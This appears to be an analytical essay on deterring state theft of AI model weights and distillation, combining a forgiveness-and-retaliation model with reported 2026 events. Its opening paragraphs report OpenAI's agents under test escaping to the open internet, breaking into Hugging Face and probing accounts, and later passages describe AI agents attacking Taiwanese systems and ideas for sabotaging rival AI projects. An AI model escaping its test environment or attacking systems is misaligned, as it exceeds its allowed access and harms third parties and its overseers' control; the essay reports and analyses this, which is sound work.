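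OpenAI could also have known sooner. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. In July, the agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours and downloaded private source code. OpenAI conceded in its August report that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A prompt response in May might have prevented the attack.

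In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers saw this as an attempt to find a way in but found no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Hugging Face noticed the large attack in July within days, but the quieter probing in May went unexplained for about four months, roughly the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, until an outsider found it.

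## Stolen model weights and the limits of each remedy

A state that takes four months to identify a thief can still let some thefts pass without inviting more, but fewer than a state that identifies thieves at once. Suppose it has a chance p of both detecting a theft and blaming the right party. When it does, it forgives with probability q and otherwise retaliates L months after the theft. The thief gains c and can expect to lose p × (1 − q) × δ^L × b, so forgiveness is safe only if

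q ≤ 1 − c/(p·δ^L·b).

With certain detection and a one-month response, the longer condition reduces to the generosity limit, 1 − c/(δb). It extends that formula and is not a published result. For b = 3c and δ = 0.9 per month, it gives these limits.

| Months before the response (L) | p = 100% | p = 70% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 47% | 26% |
| 4 | 49% | 27% | None |
| 7 | 30% | 0.4% | None |
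| 10 | 4% | None | None |
| 13 | None | None | None |

"None" means that theft pays even against a state that never forgives. At thirteen months no forgiveness rate deters, however good the detection.

States need to forgive more when false alarms are common, but they can safely forgive less when detection is slow or often fails. The next table compares the forgiveness two states need with the most they can safely give, assuming that p is 70 per cent and that they want to hold back in at least 95 per cent of months. False alarms here include thefts by outsiders that a state blames on its rival. They also lower the safe limit a little, because p in the formula becomes p minus the false-alarm rate.

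| False alarms per quiet month | Forgiveness needed | Safe limit, one-month response | Safe limit, four-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 46% | 26% |
| 3% | 21% | 45% | 24% |
| 5% | 39% | 43% | 22% |
| 10% | 62% | 38% | 15% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the states can only just achieve both aims with a four-month lag. At 5 per cent, they have to respond within about a month, and at 10 per cent no forgiveness rate achieves both. A rate of 5 per cent is plausible. It would result if outsiders stole from each state once every four months and the victim blamed its rival one time in five.

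### Why weights strain the model

So far we have assumed that each theft gains the thief a modest c, and that the thief can take another c the next month. Model weights don't fit that pattern well. One successful copy gives the thief the whole model, so it may not need to steal again for some time. The victim can't recall the copy, since the thief can store duplicates anywhere.

Suppose the weights are worth 10c to B. With p at 70 per cent and a four-month lag, B loses only 1.4c on average from a single reprisal. Even if detection were certain and the response took one month, B would lose only 2.7c. At the four-month lag, A would have to steal from B for 13 months in a row, without B stealing back, to make the original theft unprofitable. If B did steal back and the thefts continued on both sides for ever, B would expect to lose about 9.2c, less than the 10c it gained.

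This assumes that A can take only ordinary secrets in return. If A can copy B's best model, B's loss is also large, and one reprisal is enough to deter B if it would lose at least 2.2 times what it gained. B might lose that much if the two states have equally good models and losing exclusive use of a model hurts more than acquiring the rival's helps. It probably wouldn't if it is behind, because it then has more to gain from theft and less to lose. B can also tighten its security after the theft, since it knows a reprisal may be coming.

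Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear. This makes them less tempting to steal, but the thief gets most of the benefit early. If the benefit shrinks by a tenth every month and B's monthly discount factor is 0.9, B has received 57 per cent of the total value after four months. A reprisal at that point could not take that away, even if it destroyed every copy.

How long stolen weights stay valuable depends partly on how fast the thief can build its own models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually goes six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another company's weights would then stay useful to it for longer. Export controls on chips may therefore raise the gain from theft,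 although running a large stolen model also takes chips.

### One theft, and the wrong suspect

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to copy each other's model weights. On 1 March 2027 a third state, C, copies the weights of A's newest model through servers in B. A's engineers find the traces on 1 July and blame B. On 1 October an informant tells A that C was responsible. Any later theft between A and B also takes four months to discover, and the victim identifies the thief 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens under each rule if it is followed as written.

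| A's and B's rule | What A does | Later thefts between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | Steals from B in July | 3.3 on average |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 1 in 4 | Steals in July with a 75% chance | 1.6 on average |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Holds back | None |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Steals in July, then accepts B's reprisal | 1.7 on average |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Steals in July and again in November | At least 3 |
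| Waiting three months for evidence | Holds back, then learns the truth | None |
| Retaliating only when the culprit is clear | Holds back | None |

Contrition works here only because A learns the truth before B retaliates in November. A then knows that its own theft was the first offence between the two, so it does not retaliate against B's reprisal. If A had not learned the truth by then, the two would feud as they would after any false alarm.

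Under win-stay, lose-shift, the truth makes no difference. A gains from its July theft, so it steals again in November. B, having discovered the first theft, also steals in November. If both then notice their losses, they stop in March 2028, a year after C's theft.

Tit-for-two-tats avoids the feud, but A would also have held back if B really had stolen the weights. Leaving one theft unpunished is tolerable in ordinary espionage because it avoids feuds, but with weights, one theft may be all B wants. Generosity has a milder version of the same problem, since forgiving one theft in four is just within the limit for a theft worth c but not for one worth 10c.

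Waiting succeeds because the informant comes forward in time. By October, seven months after the theft, the threat of retaliation has lasted as long as it can at these values. In general, another month of investigation preserves deterrence only if it multiplies p by at least 1/δ, an increase of about 11 per cent. If p starts at 70 per cent, it can rise fast enough to offset the delay for at most three months. A may still want to wait longer to avoid punishing the wrong state, but this would weaken deterrence somewhat.

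A rule that demands clear evidence does well without an informant, because A doesn't treat the location of a server as proof. It would have failed if C had planted more convincing evidence. It also seems best suited to weights, since a mistaken reprisal is as irreversible as the original theft. If A copies B's newest model in July and learns in October that B was innocent, A can't prove that it has given up the copy.

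None of the rules recovers A's weights. A can direct its response at C in October, but on the assumptions above, C will already have gained 77 per cent of the model's value.

### The accusation of September 2026

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The confirmed losses are mostly leaks by people with legitimate access. In January 2024, for example, the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Victims may have missed thefts or kept them quiet. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*, the American congressman Ro Khanna has asked five leading AI companies to disclose all known attempts by China and other adversaries to gain illegal access to their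 models.

American agencies have alleged distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation isn't illegal, can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation is closer than weight theft to the repeated thefts in the basic model, because a distiller has to keep sending questions, while a weight thief gets an exact copy in one go.

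The victim can also respond while distillation is under way. The American agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or quietly switch them to weaker models, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* explains. This makes distillation less useful without a reprisal that might set off a cycle of retaliation, though some innocent customers will get worse answers and not know why.

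On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had done this since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

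By then the earliest of this conduct was at least 20 months old. If b is 3c, a reprisal that late deters only a rival with a monthly δ of about 0.95 or more. Detection had taken much less time. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, and American officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators in July 2026, according to Khaleej Times. Most of the delay came between the first private suspicion and the formal public accusation. Companies that run their models as a service can detect distillation quickly because every question passes through their own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that on 10 September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges, made between May and July through over 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent.

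American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies meant it that way, a government that required 70 per cent confidence might or might not hold Beijing responsible. Saying that Beijing knew of the theft is also a weaker charge than saying that it directed the theft.

The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek later issued updated versions of V3 and R1, which may explain part of the discrepancy, though GPT-5 still falls outside the stated period. The rest of the accusation may well be sound, but such errors make it easier for DeepSeek to dismiss all of it.

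China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The longer text of the reply in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* adds that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and that their user agreements contain unfair geographic restrictions. The ministry also offered to discuss the matter in the planned intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning asked the United States to stop making "false allegations", according to that ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao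 Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026).

This reply disputes both the facts and the rule. The ministry had done the same in July, after American accusations against Moonshot AI. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied any distillation of American models while arguing that companies in both countries distil. Better forensics could settle whether Alibaba ran the accounts, but not whether running them broke any understanding between the two governments. The evidence is also mostly private. Another Chinese state press article, Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had provided none. The agencies did publish lists of models and techniques, but not the underlying records.

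### A dispute without retaliation in kind

The United States has no obvious way to retaliate in kind for distillation. Leading Chinese developers already publish the weights of many of their models, so copying those models would not punish them. Both governments have taken other measures since September, but it is hard to tell which are reprisals and what they are reprisals for.

In mid-October China proposed export controls on advanced AI that would cover some model weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the thresholds include at least two trillion parameters, with exemptions for technology already in the public domain. The Commerce Ministry gave safety and preventing misuse as its reasons. A consultant quoted in the article saw the proposal as a signal that China wouldn't stand still just because relations with the West were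 steadier. Washington can't be sure whether this is the promised countermeasure, a long-planned update of a list that China revises regularly, or both.

The United States then ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and on 19 October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. By then 53 months had passed since Ding began copying files, and the case against him had weakened. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge had dismissed the economic espionage charges on which a jury convicted Ding, and had sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A government that waited for the verdict before responding would have acted on a finding that the judge later threw out.

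China's Commerce Ministry objected to both measures in one statement, calling the first an abuse of national security and the second malicious (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of AI chips to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

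Trump and Xi left the disputes over chips and AI unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even so, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* contrasts the friendly meeting with the tit-for-tat of the previous year's trade war. An economist at the bank Natixis told NDTV that China needed to stop the escalation of export controls and should hold off on reimposing its own controls on rare earths. China's restraint could reflect forgiveness or a calculation that further retaliation would hurt it more. The two look the same from Washington, and American officials could take either as proof that pressure works. The day after the meeting, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report recommending that the United States penalize illicit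 extraction from its models.

### Whether AI agents hide the culprit

AI can affect both parts of p, the chance of noticing a theft and the chance of blaming the right party. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI makes Chinese intrusions harder to trace and punish. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which up to eight AI agents targeted Taiwanese government systems for four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used.

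An American company such as Anthropic can watch for misuse of its models and report it. Lee complains that Chinese developers don't publish such reports. A hacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no records with any company. The same would be true of a state that used stolen weights to attack others. Agents can also carry out an attack that nobody specifically ordered. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that when agents probed Canada's national library and archives, researchers at the non-profit Transluce thought their behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confirm the link.

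Defenders can also use AI to sort through evidence. Hugging Face analysed its July break-in within hours but did not identify who was responsible from that analysis. Anthropic used records of its own service to link a phishing campaign against Ukraine to a group whose methods matched those of Russian hackers. The same group had used AI to rewrite its malware whenever security software flagged it, so neither side is likely to keep the advantage for long.

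Faster detection can make up for poorer attribution. Suppose a state now detects 80 per cent of thefts and blames the right party for 87.5 per cent of those, so p is 70 per cent. If AI raises detection to 95 per cent but lowers correct attribution to 60 per cent, p falls to 57 per cent. With a four-month lag, the safe forgiveness rate drops from 27 to 11 per cent. If AI also shortens the lag to one month, the safe rate rises to 35 per cent. But the state now blames the wrong party, or nobody, for 40 per cent of the thefts it detects. More of its reprisals will hit an innocent rival unless it retaliates only on clear evidence.

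### Security, constant contest and sabotage

Some strategists would rather not depend on the rival's restraint, and the simplest alternative is to make weights hard to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights and defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They recommended keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and preparing for theft by insiders. Their survey of the industry is now more than two years old, but the levels remain in use. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, refers to them.

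*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a later step, in which Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 83 days to copy it, which gives the defender a chance to detect the theft before it is complete. Anthropic designed these protections mainly against attackers other than the most capable states, so they don't solve the problem between two leading powers.

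Security also makes threats more effective if the victim punishes failed attempts. With weights worth 10c and an expected loss of 1.4c from a single reprisal, an attempt is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 14 per cent of attempts succeed. Keeping the success rate below that level is much easier than stopping every attack. But A then has to retaliate over intrusions in which nobody took anything, and that is when it is easiest to mistake a lost contractor or a stray AI agent for a thief.

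Persistent engagement starts from the view that threats of later punishment don't prevent ordinary cyber intrusions. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018, and Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett set out the theory in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They argue that networked states are always in contact and able to exploit one another's weaknesses, so a defender should continually look for and disrupt hostile operations, often outside its own networks. The defender doesn't have to wait for a theft or forgive one. Detection lag matters less because the aim is to make each operation less productive. Under the theory, rivals may also develop tacit limits through this contact.

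If two states are trying to stay out of each other's laboratories, an operation by one to disrupt the other's hackers can look like preparation for theft. Each side would find the other in its networks more often and have to guess why, which would cause more false alarms. The cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey warned in 2019 that constant engagement might provoke more aggression instead of leading to stable limits. The two states could reduce the danger by contesting each other's hacking infrastructure but leaving AI laboratories alone.

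Even exposed infrastructure can last a long time. Lee reports that in August 2026 American authorities seized the web domains of a scanning platform and a relay service used by hackers working for the Chinese state. The group had been active since May 2018, and its later intrusions reached laboratories of the US Department of Energy. One long-lived group doesn't show that disruption failed overall, because nobody knows how much more the group would have achieved unhindered.

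The most drastic proposal is to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals can be expected to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and they think it already deters states to some extent because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. Rivals could covertly degrade a training run, launch cyberattacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, physically attack data centres.

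The proposal aims to stop dominance rather than punish theft, but it is relevant to the problem of large gains. With p at 70 per cent and a four-month lag, deterring a theft worth 10c takes a penalty of about 22c. Losing a large data centre might be a penalty of that size, unlike losing a few months' secrets. However, a victim that blamed the wrong state would destroy an innocent party's data centre, and could expect a far worse response than another theft.

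Critics have focused on whether rivals could see enough to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states could miss a rival's progress or wrongly believe that it was close to a breakthrough. Data centres and chip purchases are visible, but they reveal little about better algorithms. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that spies would fill some of the gaps, and that a threat may deter even if its trigger is vague. But then each state needs agents inside the other's laboratories, and these are hard to distinguish from agents sent to steal model weights.

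Stolen weights would make observation harder still. A state that copied a frontier model would not need the long training run its rivals were watching for. Those rivals would have to detect the theft or notice the model in use.
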